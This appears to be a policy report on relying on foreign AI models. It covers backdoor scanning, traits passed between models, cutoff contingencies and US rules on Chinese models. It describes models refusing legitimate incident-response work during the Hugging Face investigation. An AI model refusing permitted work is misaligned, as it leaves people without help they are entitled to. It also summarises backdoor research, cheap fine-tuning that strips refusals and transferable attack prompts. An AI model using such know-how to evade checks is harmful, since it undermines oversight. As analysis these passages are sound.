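
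How much a clean scan should reassure an importer depends on how likely the scanner is to catch a backdoor. Suppose an importer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model has one. If the scanner catches 36 out of 41, as in the tests, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.6 percent. If it catches only one in five of the backdoors that a skilled government might build, a clean result lowers it only to about 4 percent. Nobody outside such a government knows the second rate, since researchers have mostly tested scanners on backdoors that they or other researchers made. The fact that nobody has publicly reported finding a backdoor is therefore decent evidence against crude backdoors in popular models but weak evidence against sophisticated ones.

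### What derivatives inherit

Most companies adapt open weights before using them. Fine-tuning usually alters only a small part of the information in a model, according to *Inherited Weights* (2026). Even under a new name, a derivative keeps most of its base model's knowledge, its cultural assumptions and any private text it memorized, and it may also keep a backdoor. The base model's license also applies to the derivative.

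A base model's weaknesses also pass to the models built from it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that attack prompts developed against a base model work better on its derivatives than prompts developed against unrelated models. An attacker who studies Qwen, which is free to download, therefore gets a head start against the more than 100,000 derivatives that Luong counted. Sites such as Hugging Face let developers name the base model they used but don't require or verify this. One method of finding backdoors works less well without the base model's weights, so a buyer who doesn't know the base model is also less able to check the product for them.

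Distillation can pass a fault to a model from another country. One of the smaller versions of R1 that DeepSeek published is Meta's Llama, an American model, trained further on R1's answers. CrowdStrike found the same pattern of insecure code in the Llama version, often in a more extreme form. A company that checked only where the base model came from would have classified this version as American.

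In 2025, researchers showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed everything but the numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers then named cats as its favorite animal more often. The effect mostly required the teacher and student to share the same base model.

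Later work suggests the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the model's default instructions. In one test, a Qwen model named wolves in 9 percent of its answers before training and 50 percent afterwards, but only 13 percent if the researchers removed those instructions.

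How long a trait persists over generations is a bigger concern than how strong it is. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model a preference for owls and passed it along chains of ten students, each trained only on numbers generated by the model before it. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100 percent to 56 percent in the first student and 21 percent in the tenth. Without the default instructions, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but the trait was still detectable in their internal activity. A tester who saw only those answers would have wrongly concluded that the trait was gone. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains partly because the teachers' data was likely to transmit the trait well, so it may fade faster in other chains.

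### Why a model can't pass an assay

A magnet maker that doubts a shipment of dysprosium oxide can send a sample to a laboratory. The laboratory measures the impurities, and the specification lists how much of each the magnets can tolerate.

No one can list every possible input to a general-purpose model, because people can ask it anything. A ten-word prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 words could take 10⁵⁰ forms, whereas CrowdStrike's large test used 6,050 different prompts per model. Testing can estimate how often a model fails on ordinary work, but it provides very little evidence about a trigger that nobody thought to include.

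The comparison with minerals works better for narrow jobs, because the buyer can specify almost completely what the model should do. If a bank uses a model only to sort complaints into twelve categories, a hidden behavior can at worst misfile complaints, and staff can check a sample of them. The bank can't write such a complete specification for an agent that writes software, reads email and issues refunds. How much an importer needs to worry about embedded behavior therefore depends at least as much on what it lets the model do as on where the model came from.

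Copying also makes testing easier, because one laboratory can test a model for everyone who runs an identical file, whereas every shipment of oxide needs its own sample. If someone finds a fault, all of those users can learn about it at once.

Every copy of a faulty model has the same fault until it is replaced with a corrected version. A bad batch of metal affects only the factories that bought it, and others can carry on with metal from elsewhere. Storing several models might not give a country similar protection, because some could be derivatives of the same base under different names. The danger would be greatest during a cutoff, when hospitals, banks and ministries might all switch to the stored model in the same week and its developer would no longer be allowed to send them a corrected version.

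## Policies that protect against loss of access

Governments that depend on foreign minerals pay for second suppliers, domestic production, guaranteed prices and supply agreements. Each policy has a counterpart for AI models, and the June 2026 cutoff is a rough test of which ones work. It was a mild test because Anthropic's other models kept running. Fable had also been available for only three days, according to the technology research firm Gartner, so few customers can have built much on it.

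### Several providers and a rehearsed switch

Woodward and Rogoyski want organizations to have at least two independent model suppliers, preferably in different producer states, plus one open-weight model they can run at home. Forrester's *Total Recall*, another research firm's advice to companies, recommends putting a layer of software between a company's products and the model, so that the company can send requests to any of several providers. It also recommends testing the fallback models before they are needed and listing every process whose code names a specific model.

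A second provider helps less if one order could stop both. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 4 percent chance that Washington cuts a country's users off from any given American developer, and a 1 percent chance that it cuts them off from all American developers. A bank with one American provider then has about a 5 percent chance of losing service. With two, the chance falls to about 1.2 percent, if orders against different developers are independent. Only a supplier outside the United States would reduce the 1 percent risk of losing all American developers. For a European bank, that would probably mean running a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, because using a Chinese service would send customers' data to China.

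Switching costs more when the model is part of a larger cloud contract. Tran (2026) notes in *Who Can Change Course?* that leaving a cloud provider can involve rewriting applications, moving large datasets, replacing login and monitoring systems, and retraining staff. A government with full legal authority over a service may still be unable to change its supplier without interrupting the service.

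Large buyers already diversify their sources of AI models. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), even Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, put Meta's Llama models into its products and developed its own Phi models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the White House told American national security agencies in a June 2026 memorandum to use models from diverse suppliers and keep control of their own systems.

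Hugging Face needed a fallback model in July 2026, when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff first tried Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analyzing an attack from launching one. The staff got further with a compressed version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. They needed a model that no provider could restrict, even though no government had cut off their access.

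A tested fallback would have spared most customers a hurried switch in June, though it would have helped least in cybersecurity.

### National models and national computers

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts government-backed projects to build national AI capacity, often called "sovereign AI". By June 2026 it had found 184 in 67 countries and the European Union. According to the center's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, 59 percent provide computing power, 32 percent develop or adapt models, and 9 percent assemble data.

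The ten biggest spenders account for about 90 percent of the money that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. These totals combine announced plans with money already spent, so actual spending could be distributed differently. More than three-fifths of the computing and model projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and August.

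Most countries adapt foreign open-weight models. Of the 25 model projects that disclose a base model, 14 use Meta's Llama. About 40 percent of all model projects instead train a model from scratch. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of the models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion weights, and 70 billion is one-fortieth of the number in Kimi K3.

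Small models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned model outperforms Meta's Llama Scout at this task. In South Korea, SK Telecom trained a larger model, A.X K1, with government support. It has 519 billion weights and took about 73 days to train on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, that training would cost about $5 million to $8 million, excluding staff, data and failed attempts.

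India's public computing program, one of the most ambitious, still depends on American suppliers. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) reports that the program had 38,000 AI chips in early 2026, all from American companies. India has had more success with Sarvam, a model family for its 22 national languages, which lets rural patients get medical advice through WhatsApp. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports that some Indians proposed a fund of $5 billion a year after the June cutoff. That would pay for roughly one frontier-sized cluster of chips a year.

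The UAE has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. It worked with both American and Chinese companies until Washington put it on an export restrictions list in 2023. It then reduced its ties with China and adopted American security standards. Joshi concludes that this deepened its reliance on Washington.

Britain has bought less than the UAE but seems clearer about what it is buying. According to Chatham House, its plans distinguish public computers, private ones in Britain, and foreign partners' machines. Isambard-AI, its main public AI supercomputer, draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The government aims for domestic inference, skilled testers and national models, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that it doesn't claim in official documents that Britain will match the leaders.

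None of these programs would have replaced Fable in June. A domestic computer would have helped only organizations that already had a working model on it and had practiced switching. Spending on inference therefore prepares a government for the next cutoff better than spending on training does, although Woodward and Rogoyski say most of the announced money goes to training.

### Paying for open-weight models

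The guaranteed price at the Mountain Pass mine works because MP Materials sells every kilogram it produces. An open-weight developer gives its model away, so a government has no sale price to top up. The government can instead offer the developer computing time, fund a training run, or sign a contract with the developer to adapt and host the model for public offices.

In its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes that the EU use contracts to direct some of the roughly €2 trillion that European public bodies spend each year to European open-weight developers. It also proposes giving open projects priority on public AI computers. But it warns against requiring open models where closed ones are much better. It reports that models from Mistral, the leading European developer, trail the best American and Chinese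 ones by 6 to 12 months and cost more per token. This gap would matter little to a city drafting routine letters, but it might matter a lot to a national cybersecurity agency.

Mistral hasn't become the usual base for governments' own models either. consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter post by a co-author of the CNAS index, finds no new national project built on Mistral between Poland's in February 2025 and the end of that year. New European projects increasingly trained their models from scratch.

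American efforts are mostly private. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since GPT-2. Brookings points to the startups Poolside and Reflection, but says open-weight companies have attracted far less investment than OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, American public bodies put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, about 7 percent of what private investors put into American AI in 2025 alone.

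A subsidized model loses value much faster than a subsidized mine. At the July 2025 price of $63, the US government would pay 43 percent of the guaranteed price of MP's oxide, but oxide produced in 2035 will be as useful as today's. The price of reaching a given benchmark score with an AI model falls at least fivefold a year. If a government guaranteed a developer $1 per million tokens for running a particular model, equivalent answers would sell for at most 20 cents after one year and 4 cents after two. By then the government would be paying at least 96 percent of the guaranteed price for a model that few buyers would choose.

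The developer could train a new model each year, but the leaders' training budgets have been growing about 3.5-fold a year. A lab that spent $10 million on a run this year and wanted to stay the same distance behind would need $35 million next year, $123 million the year after and $429 million in the fourth year, or about $600 million over four years. A contract could limit the government's losses by paying for a series of releases, with each payment depending on how the new model compares with the best open-weight one at the time. The government could stop paying once the developer fell too far behind.

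A government that needs only a fixed level of AI ability, such as enough to sort complaints in its own language, can get it more cheaply every year. Subsidizing open-weight models also has an advantage over subsidizing a mine, because every ally can have a full copy of the result. The drawback is that each ally can wait for another to pay.

### Agreements on access

The standing assurances that Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate have four parts, and each would have worked differently in June 2026.

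- **Criteria** would have let importers see which models were at risk. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern, and asks for a transparent process set out in law.
- **Notice** would have helped customers most, because the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect at once. But a government that thinks a model can build cyberweapons won't leave it running for another month. Any agreement would probably make an exception for emergencies, and the producer state would decide what counts as one.
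- **Exemptions** are possible, as the list of trusted partners on June 26 showed. They would have worked on the first evening only if Anthropic had already verified which customers qualified, so allies should ask for that list to exist before a crisis.
- **Remedies** are the hardest to get, because a provider that obeys a government order hasn't failed its customers in the usual sense. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest a right to buy a fallback, which would be more useful during a cutoff than compensation years later.

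An importer also needs something to offer in return. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, considers a bargain in which the United States promises access to frontier models in exchange for commitments on safety and security. According to the memo, this would work best for countries that have something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. It also warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because its customers will then look for other suppliers, much as importers do after a mineral restriction.

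The UAE has done more than most countries to secure access to American AI. It hosts American supercomputers and invests in American firms, and Joshi describes these commitments as a form of insurance. The UAE has also accepted limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for access. Few countries could afford similar hosting and investment.

### Why Europe built its own GPS

Europe's experience with GPS suggests that allies may not trust even a good promise. The American military built GPS and for years deliberately limited its civilian signal to a precision of about 100 meters, a practice called Selective Availability. President Clinton ended it in May 2000, partly because American officials feared that it would encourage other countries to build rival systems. The US government says on its page *Selective Availability* that it has no intention of ever doing it again.

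European transport ministers approved Galileo, a rival to GPS, in March 2002 despite American lobbying against it. In December 2001, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz had written to European defense ministries, warning that Galileo's signals might interfere with the American military's. Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, puts the likelihood that Washington would have switched off GPS for Europe at "nil". He writes that American officials found Europe's explanation for building Galileo hard to believe and suspected that the real motive was commercial.

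In *Inside Galileo*, Hein, who represented Germany in the early planning of Europe's satellite navigation system, calls several of the official economic arguments for it misconceived or greatly exaggerated. He thinks only two motives were sound: ending the American monopoly and making Europe a provider of advanced technology. Galileo is therefore imperfect evidence about distrust of a foreign supplier, because Europe also wanted an industry. Many European armed forces already had agreements with Washington on using GPS, and at first they considered Galileo's secure signal a costly duplicate. Hein argues that recent wars have made an independent system a major strategic asset.

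Galileo gave Europe its own working satellite navigation system, but it was slow and expensive to build. When the EU's auditors reviewed the project, it was five years late and €2.25 billion over its original €3.33 billion estimate, according to Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Lambastes Galileo Satellite Navigation Program*. French auditors, whose figures included a related European system, later put the cost at $14.2 billion against an original $5 billion and the delay at 13 years, according to GPS Daily's *European Satellite Project Over Budget 13 Years Late*. An American colleague told Hein that the competition had led to many improvements in GPS.

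Allies have more reason to doubt U.S. assurances about AI models than Europe had to doubt those about GPS, because Washington has already cut off allies' access to models once. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

In 2007 Washington made its promise not to degrade the civilian GPS signal harder to break by deciding to buy the next generation of satellites without the equipment needed to degrade it. The closest equivalent for AI would be to let an ally hold a closed model's weights on its own computers, so that a later order could not cut off its access. The developer would have to trust the ally to guard the weights against theft, and the arrangement would cover only versions already delivered.

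Galileo is a less useful precedent for building a rival model. A 100,000-chip cluster costs $3 billion to $5 billion, about what planners first expected Galileo to cost. But a navigation satellite remains useful for many years, whereas a frontier developer soon needs a bigger cluster.

### A country with $300 million

A hypothetical country of ten million people has $300 million to spend over five years, and its ministers are choosing between a national frontier model and domestic inference capacity with several foreign suppliers.

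Woodward and Rogoyski report that chips account for roughly half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model. This leaves $150 million to $200 million for chips, enough to buy about 3,000 to 6,700 at the prices they give for large clusters. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, the country would need between six months and more than a year to reach 10²⁶ operations, one of the thresholds in China's draft catalog. A 100,000-chip cluster would take 12 days. Real training would take longer than these estimates, and the country would have no money for a second model.

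For the same $300 million, the ministers could buy:

- twenty racks of chips at two sites, each rack able to run roughly one copy of a model the size of Kimi K3, for about $100 million;
- staff to test, adapt and operate models, at $20 million a year;
- electricity, buildings and repairs, for $50 million;
- further training of four open-weight models in the national language or for particular public services, for $20 million;
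- contracts with two foreign providers and regular practice at switching between them, for $30 million.

These amounts are illustrative but fit the ranges that Woodward and Rogoyski give. The next table compares the two plans under three kinds of cutoff.

| What happens | National frontier model | Domestic inference and several suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Washington restricts one American developer | Chips may be busy training, and users need another provider | Users switch to the other provider |
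| Washington cuts the country off from all American models for a year | Its own model, or open weights on the same chips | Best open weights, already tested, falling further behind each month |
| Washington and Beijing both withhold new models | Its own model and a team that can train another | Stored weights and a team that can adapt them |

The national model does better only in the last case. It also has clearer provenance, because the country chose the training data. But once training ended, the same chips could run open-weight models, and a free one would probably be better than the one the country paid to train. If ministers mainly want a team with training experience, they could get one for much less money by funding a smaller model like South Korea's.

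Twenty racks wouldn't serve ten million people, so the government would also have to decide in advance which users get access first. Hospitals and the agency that defends public networks have a stronger claim than offices that use AI to draft letters.

### Waste, American chips and new suppliers

The plan might never pay for itself as insurance. In the earlier illustration of a year-long cutoff, a tested fallback lowered the expected loss by $42 million a year, while this plan costs $60 million a year. The plan would roughly break even if the annual chance of a cutoff were 3 percent instead of 2. The racks therefore have to do useful work in ordinary years, and a country with less money should start by practicing switches, which costs little. Woodward and Rogoyski say that a pound spent on basic security for critical infrastructure almost certainly buys more protection today than one spent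 on training models.

Many governments have announced programs that they can't yet run. Stanford FSI finds that many lack clear funding and technical expertise, and CNAS reports that 40 percent of the countries in its index have only one project.

A domestic data center still runs on American chips. Nvidia supplies 45 percent of the computing projects in the CNAS index, and CNAS argues that building national data centers to escape American cloud companies only shifts the dependence to chips. This is true, but depending on chips is safer, because an order can stop a service within hours, while chips that a country already owns keep working for years. The protection is weaker when an American company runs the machines. Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud, for example, has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips in a system Oracle operates, and an order to Oracle might stop it as quickly as the June order stopped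 Fable.

Chinese weights also replace one foreign supplier with another, as the Centre for Future Generations points out. Their use is growing, and according to CNAS, Alibaba's Qwen now underlies national projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE. The UAE's best-known reasoning model, K2 Think, is built on Qwen, although the country had reduced its ties with China to satisfy Washington. consensusdrift sees signs that Meta and Alibaba may stop publishing their best models, which would leave many national projects without a successor to their base model. Adding a Chinese model to an American service makes an importer safer from a cutoff, but relying on Chinese models alone only changes which government could withhold the next version.

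Smaller states could pool their money to avoid both. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the vast majority of countries can't train or even host frontier models, so for many of them a shared regional computer may be the only realistic fallback. The supercomputer that the UAE is financing in India, with American chips and Indian rules on data, is an early example of sharing between two countries. Stanford FSI expects the members of a larger coalition to struggle to agree on common standards, and thinks Washington might offer some of them separate deals to stop it from forming.

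## Policies that limit which foreign models are used

Much American policy on Chinese AI models is meant to limit their use, whereas mineral policy is mostly meant to secure supply. This is because the models' weights are free and easy to get, and officials want to keep them out of sensitive work. Stockpiles and guaranteed prices can't do that, so lawmakers have drawn instead on their experience with Chinese telecom equipment.

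### Huawei, ZTE and DJI

In October 2012, the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Its public report had little technical evidence of spying, and the committee put more in a classified annex. The committee urged private companies to find other vendors but couldn't compel them. Small rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and until November 2019 they could pay for it with federal subsidies.

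In 2020, Congress created a program to remove Chinese equipment from carriers' networks, and that December gave it $1.9 billion. The Federal Communications Commission approved 126 applications totaling about $5 billion, an average of $40 million each, so at first the program could pay only about 40 percent of each claim. Congress provided the other $3 billion in December 2024, twelve years after the warning. In the meantime, some carriers kept Chinese equipment running because they couldn't afford to finish replacing it.

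DJI's cheap drones spread in a similar way, to police departments, farmers and companies that inspect power lines. In December 2025, the federal government restricted new foreign-made drone models and components but let owners keep flying the drones they had. This avoided the cost of a removal program, but companies can still use their existing DJI drones to inspect power lines.

### Easier to replace, harder to find

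The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, both Republicans, argue in their November 2026 report that models will be harder to remove than rural carriers' radios were. Evidence from the companies they investigated is mixed. DoorDash had put 25 Chinese model families into use at a cost of at least $5,000 each, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The company said that one was embedded in a larger system and could take six months to replace, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately. Rural carriers could not have replaced their radios that fast because crews had to climb every tower.

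DoorDash could answer the committees because it approves models centrally and knows which ones it runs. Cursor's customers had no list of the models behind the product. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, had built its flagship Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. Spending records don't help much in identifying Chinese models either, because Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the developers nothing.

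Models are probably easier to replace than telecom equipment but harder to find. A carrier pays once for a new radio, while a company that gives up a cheap model may pay more for every answer afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the highest-ranked American open-weight model was tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese ones.

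### A foreign service or weights at home

The comparison with Huawei also depends on who runs the model. A telecom supplier usually maintains its equipment and updates the software after the sale, so part of the fear about Huawei was that an update could turn harmless equipment into a spying tool. DeepSeek's own app carries the same risk because its operators receive every question and can change the model at any time.

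A company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own American servers avoids both problems, and the House committees agree that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Behavior embedded in the weights remains, but testing and access limits can partly address it.

A sensible policy would therefore be stricter about the service than about the weights. So far, governments haven't consistently made that distinction.

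### The rules in force

The widest American restriction is a Department of Homeland Security order covering federal civilian agencies. The department dated it July 24, 2026 and made it public in October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, or ask for an exception within 60 days. Requests go to the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, which wants a compelling reason, such as harm to an essential mission.

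Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) lists the risks that the Department of Homeland Security gives. Most concern DeepSeek's service, which runs on servers in China that intelligence agencies can access under Chinese law, so prompts could reveal information about American programs. The department's only stated concern about the models themselves is that they may contain malware or other weaknesses. Yet the order also covers third-party products built on DeepSeek's models, so an agency would have to remove such a product even if an American company hosted it and no prompt left the country.

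The order is also hardest to enforce for these third-party products, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. Private use remains legal.

A 2018 U.S. law lets the government issue orders that exclude particular suppliers. Officials published the first such order in September 2025, against the software company Acronis, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025). These orders apply only to the companies they name, so Alibaba's Qwen, which American firms use widely, is unaffected unless officials issue another order that covers it.

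Other American rules are a patchwork:

- **Defense and intelligence.** A law passed in December 2025 restricts DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' national security systems. The Defense Department already bars its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, according to a July 2026 letter from Senator Cotton's office. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wants to add other Chinese models and extend the contractor ban to the whole government.
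- **States.** Texas, New York and Virginia restricted DeepSeek on government devices in early 2025, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that also covered other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech (2025), a legal blog. Virginia's order reaches contractors using state equipment and anyone on a state wireless network.
- **Congress.** The No Adversarial AI Act would ban models from China and other foreign adversaries across federal agencies, with exceptions for uses such as research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*. In October 2026, its sponsor, John Moolenaar, was still describing what it would do "if passed", in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

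The Commerce Department could go further than any of these. Since 2019 it has had the power to block technology deals with foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It considered blocking Chinese companies' models in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). In July 2026 the administration raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese developers, James reported for Tom's Hardware. As of early December, the department doesn't appear to have done either. It has put Zhipu (Z.ai) on its Entity List, which restricts what Americans can sell to Zhipu but doesn't stop them from downloading its models.

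A ban like the one on Kaspersky would also work less well on model weights. Antivirus software needs constant updates to recognize new threats, so customers had to replace it soon after the updates stopped, whereas a downloaded model would keep running without them.

Most early measures abroad concerned DeepSeek's service. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the app in January 2025, and Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices within days. Several South Korean ministries blocked access soon after.

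### What the House chairmen recommend

The November report makes 12 recommendations, and *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main ones. The chairmen want a national effort to build American open-weight models, a standard for recording where a model comes from, an "AI bill of materials" for buyers, and systematic government testing of Chinese models. They also want to penalize illicit distillation and examine sales by American companies that prepare training data for Chinese labs. Those sales reportedly bring in about $500 million a year.

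Two of the recommendations would have the US government restrict use directly. One would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for waivers, and the other would bar them from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Neither would clearly stop Airbnb from using Qwen to answer guests.

The reach of the contract rule would depend on its wording. A 2018 law forbids agencies to contract with companies that use Huawei or ZTE equipment as an essential part of any system, even one unrelated to the government. If Congress copied that language, a software company with one small federal contract might have to remove Chinese models from its whole business. Cotton seems to want a similarly broad rule, since he hopes a contractor ban would increase demand for American models.

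The report's evidence is stronger for its recommendations on tracing models than for its bans. Composer 2 shows that a widely used product can contain a Chinese model without its customers knowing. But the committees chose Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as illustrations, and the public report does not show that Chinese weights harmed any of them, though the classified annex may contain more evidence.

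### The case against broad restrictions

In July 2026, the Little Tech Association lobbied against a ban in letters to President Trump and Commerce Secretary Lutnick on behalf of nearly 200 startups, including Proton and the investor Y Combinator. It asked for targeted safeguards and warned that broad restrictions on Chinese models would cripple the next generation of American startups, according to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration* (2026).

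Nvidia, Microsoft and others published a broader letter on July 24, by coincidence the date on the Homeland Security order. The version on Microsoft's site, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 200 signatories, who make four main arguments:

- Open weights let a hospital or a factory use a cheap model for ordinary work and save expensive ones for hard problems.
- Customers who hold the weights control their own data and can't become locked in to one provider.
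- Defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use.
- Many outside researchers can examine an open model, while a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders don't notice.

They concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", which is the House chairmen's main complaint, but they argue that protections should respond to demonstrated harms.

Many of the signatories would lose money from a ban. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run their own models, Microsoft and Amazon rent computers to such companies, and DoorDash would have to replace its 25 model families. But OpenAI and Google signed too, although a ban might bring them customers. So did CrowdStrike, the security company whose tests found that DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code after mentions of Tibet. Anthropic didn't sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said three days later that he opposed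 a blanket ban and preferred controls based on a model's abilities and risk of misuse, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026).

The coalition's letter does not mention China. This makes it easier to sign but leaves open the hardest question, which is whether a Chinese model is more dangerous than an equally open American one. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called claims of Chinese backdoors a misconception. Nobody has publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a widely used model, but current scanners might miss a sophisticated one.

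The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because the startups want targeted safeguards and a rule limited to federal systems and high-risk infrastructure could be one. The startups would have more reason to object to a contractor ban modeled on the Huawei law.

### Deciding which models are Chinese

A ban based on origin needs a test of origin. Customs officers have trouble determining the origin of dysprosium, even though a kilogram of it comes from one mine. Origin is harder to define for a model, which can have an American developer, Chinese base weights and training data generated by a third company's model. The next table applies three possible tests to products from earlier sections.

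| | Chinese developer? | Built on Chinese weights? | Trained on a Chinese model's answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Llama version of R1 | Yes | No, Meta's | Yes |
| Cursor's Composer 2 | No | Yes, Moonshot's | Not known |
| Thinking Machines' Inkling | No | None reported | Yes, early in training |

A rule based on who developed a model would miss Composer 2, and one based on where its weights came from would miss the Llama version of R1, which CrowdStrike found writes insecure code in the same pattern as the original. A rule that covered training data would catch the Llama version but might miss Composer 2. It would also ban an American model whose builders used a Chinese one to save time, and nobody could enforce it without the builders' records.

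The rule about weights, combined with a list of named developers, seems the most workable. It would cover the common case of an American company adapting Qwen. It would still be a rough guide to danger, because an American model that controls a power station may be more dangerous than a censored model that sorts restaurant complaints.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls on published weights can work only at the right chokepoints. For a ban on use, these would probably be the cloud companies and marketplaces through which many businesses rent models. The ban would be much harder to enforce against a company that keeps a copy of the model on its own machines.

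### Records of a model's origin

An AI bill of materials would list the base model and its version, the developer, and any further training. Each company in the supply chain would pass the list on to the next. Research by the network company Cisco suggests that a country label isn't enough because it can hide where a model's parts and inherited behavior came from, as Townsend (2026) reports in *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?*.

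Buyers can verify part of such a record by computing a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, and comparing it with the hash of the published model. Matching hashes mean the files are the same. But changing a single weight produces a different hash, so this check fails for any fine-tuned model. An investigator who has both files can compare the weights directly, since fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. A customer who uses the product over the internet has neither file and has to rely on clues in its behavior.

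The records would therefore depend largely on honesty, as financial accounts do, and would need audits and penalties for false statements. They are still the cheapest of the tools discussed here, because a vendor normally knows which model it downloaded. They would also be useful for reasons unrelated to China. For example, if researchers found a serious fault in Llama, every hospital with an accurate record could learn the same day whether it was affected.

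### Testing before sensitive use

CNAS (2026) recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. Just Security cites the joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3 as evidence that governments can publish results within days. It adds that Beijing would find it harder to dismiss joint findings as American protectionism.

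Testing a base model doesn't show whether a product built on it is safe. According to the House committees, someone could spend about $4,400 to cut the rate at which Zhipu's newest model refused harmful requests from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. For sensitive uses, the company that sells the finished product would have to test the product itself, and retest it after every update.

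Clean test results are also limited evidence that a model is safe. If a model makes no dangerous mistakes in 3,000 random trials, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that its true rate of such mistakes is below 0.1 percent. That may be good enough for drafting letters, but it is almost no evidence against a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

### Isolation and access limits

Isolation means running a model where it can't reach the internet or systems it doesn't need. Access limits restrict what it can do with the systems it does reach, for example by letting it read a database but not change it, or by having a person approve each payment. These measures would block a hidden instruction to send data abroad, but they wouldn't prevent censored answers.

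These limits work against both deliberate and accidental faults in models from any country, even before anyone discovers them. Chinese military buyers seem to value them too. The House committees found a project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet.

The main weakness of limits is that they make a product less useful. An assistant that can only suggest a refund saves less time than one that can issue it, so a company under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to loosen the limits.

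### A water utility

Suppose a town's water utility buys maintenance software from an American vendor. The software includes a vendor-branded assistant that is actually a fine-tuned version of Qwen running on servers in Ohio. The assistant summarizes customers' calls, and once an hour it reads the plant's sensors and suggests how much chlorine to add.

None of the federal rules described above would catch this. The utility isn't a federal agency, and the Homeland Security order covers DeepSeek. The House chairmen's rule for critical infrastructure might apply if officials decided that chlorine advice was a high-risk function. But the utility doesn't know it has a Chinese model, and the vendor may not know either if it bought the assistant from a startup.

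A required bill of materials would make the vendor ask the startup which model it uses, and the startup would have to disclose that it uses Qwen or risk a penalty for lying. The vendor could then keep Qwen for summarizing calls and replace it for chlorine-related tasks, or keep it for both and test it.

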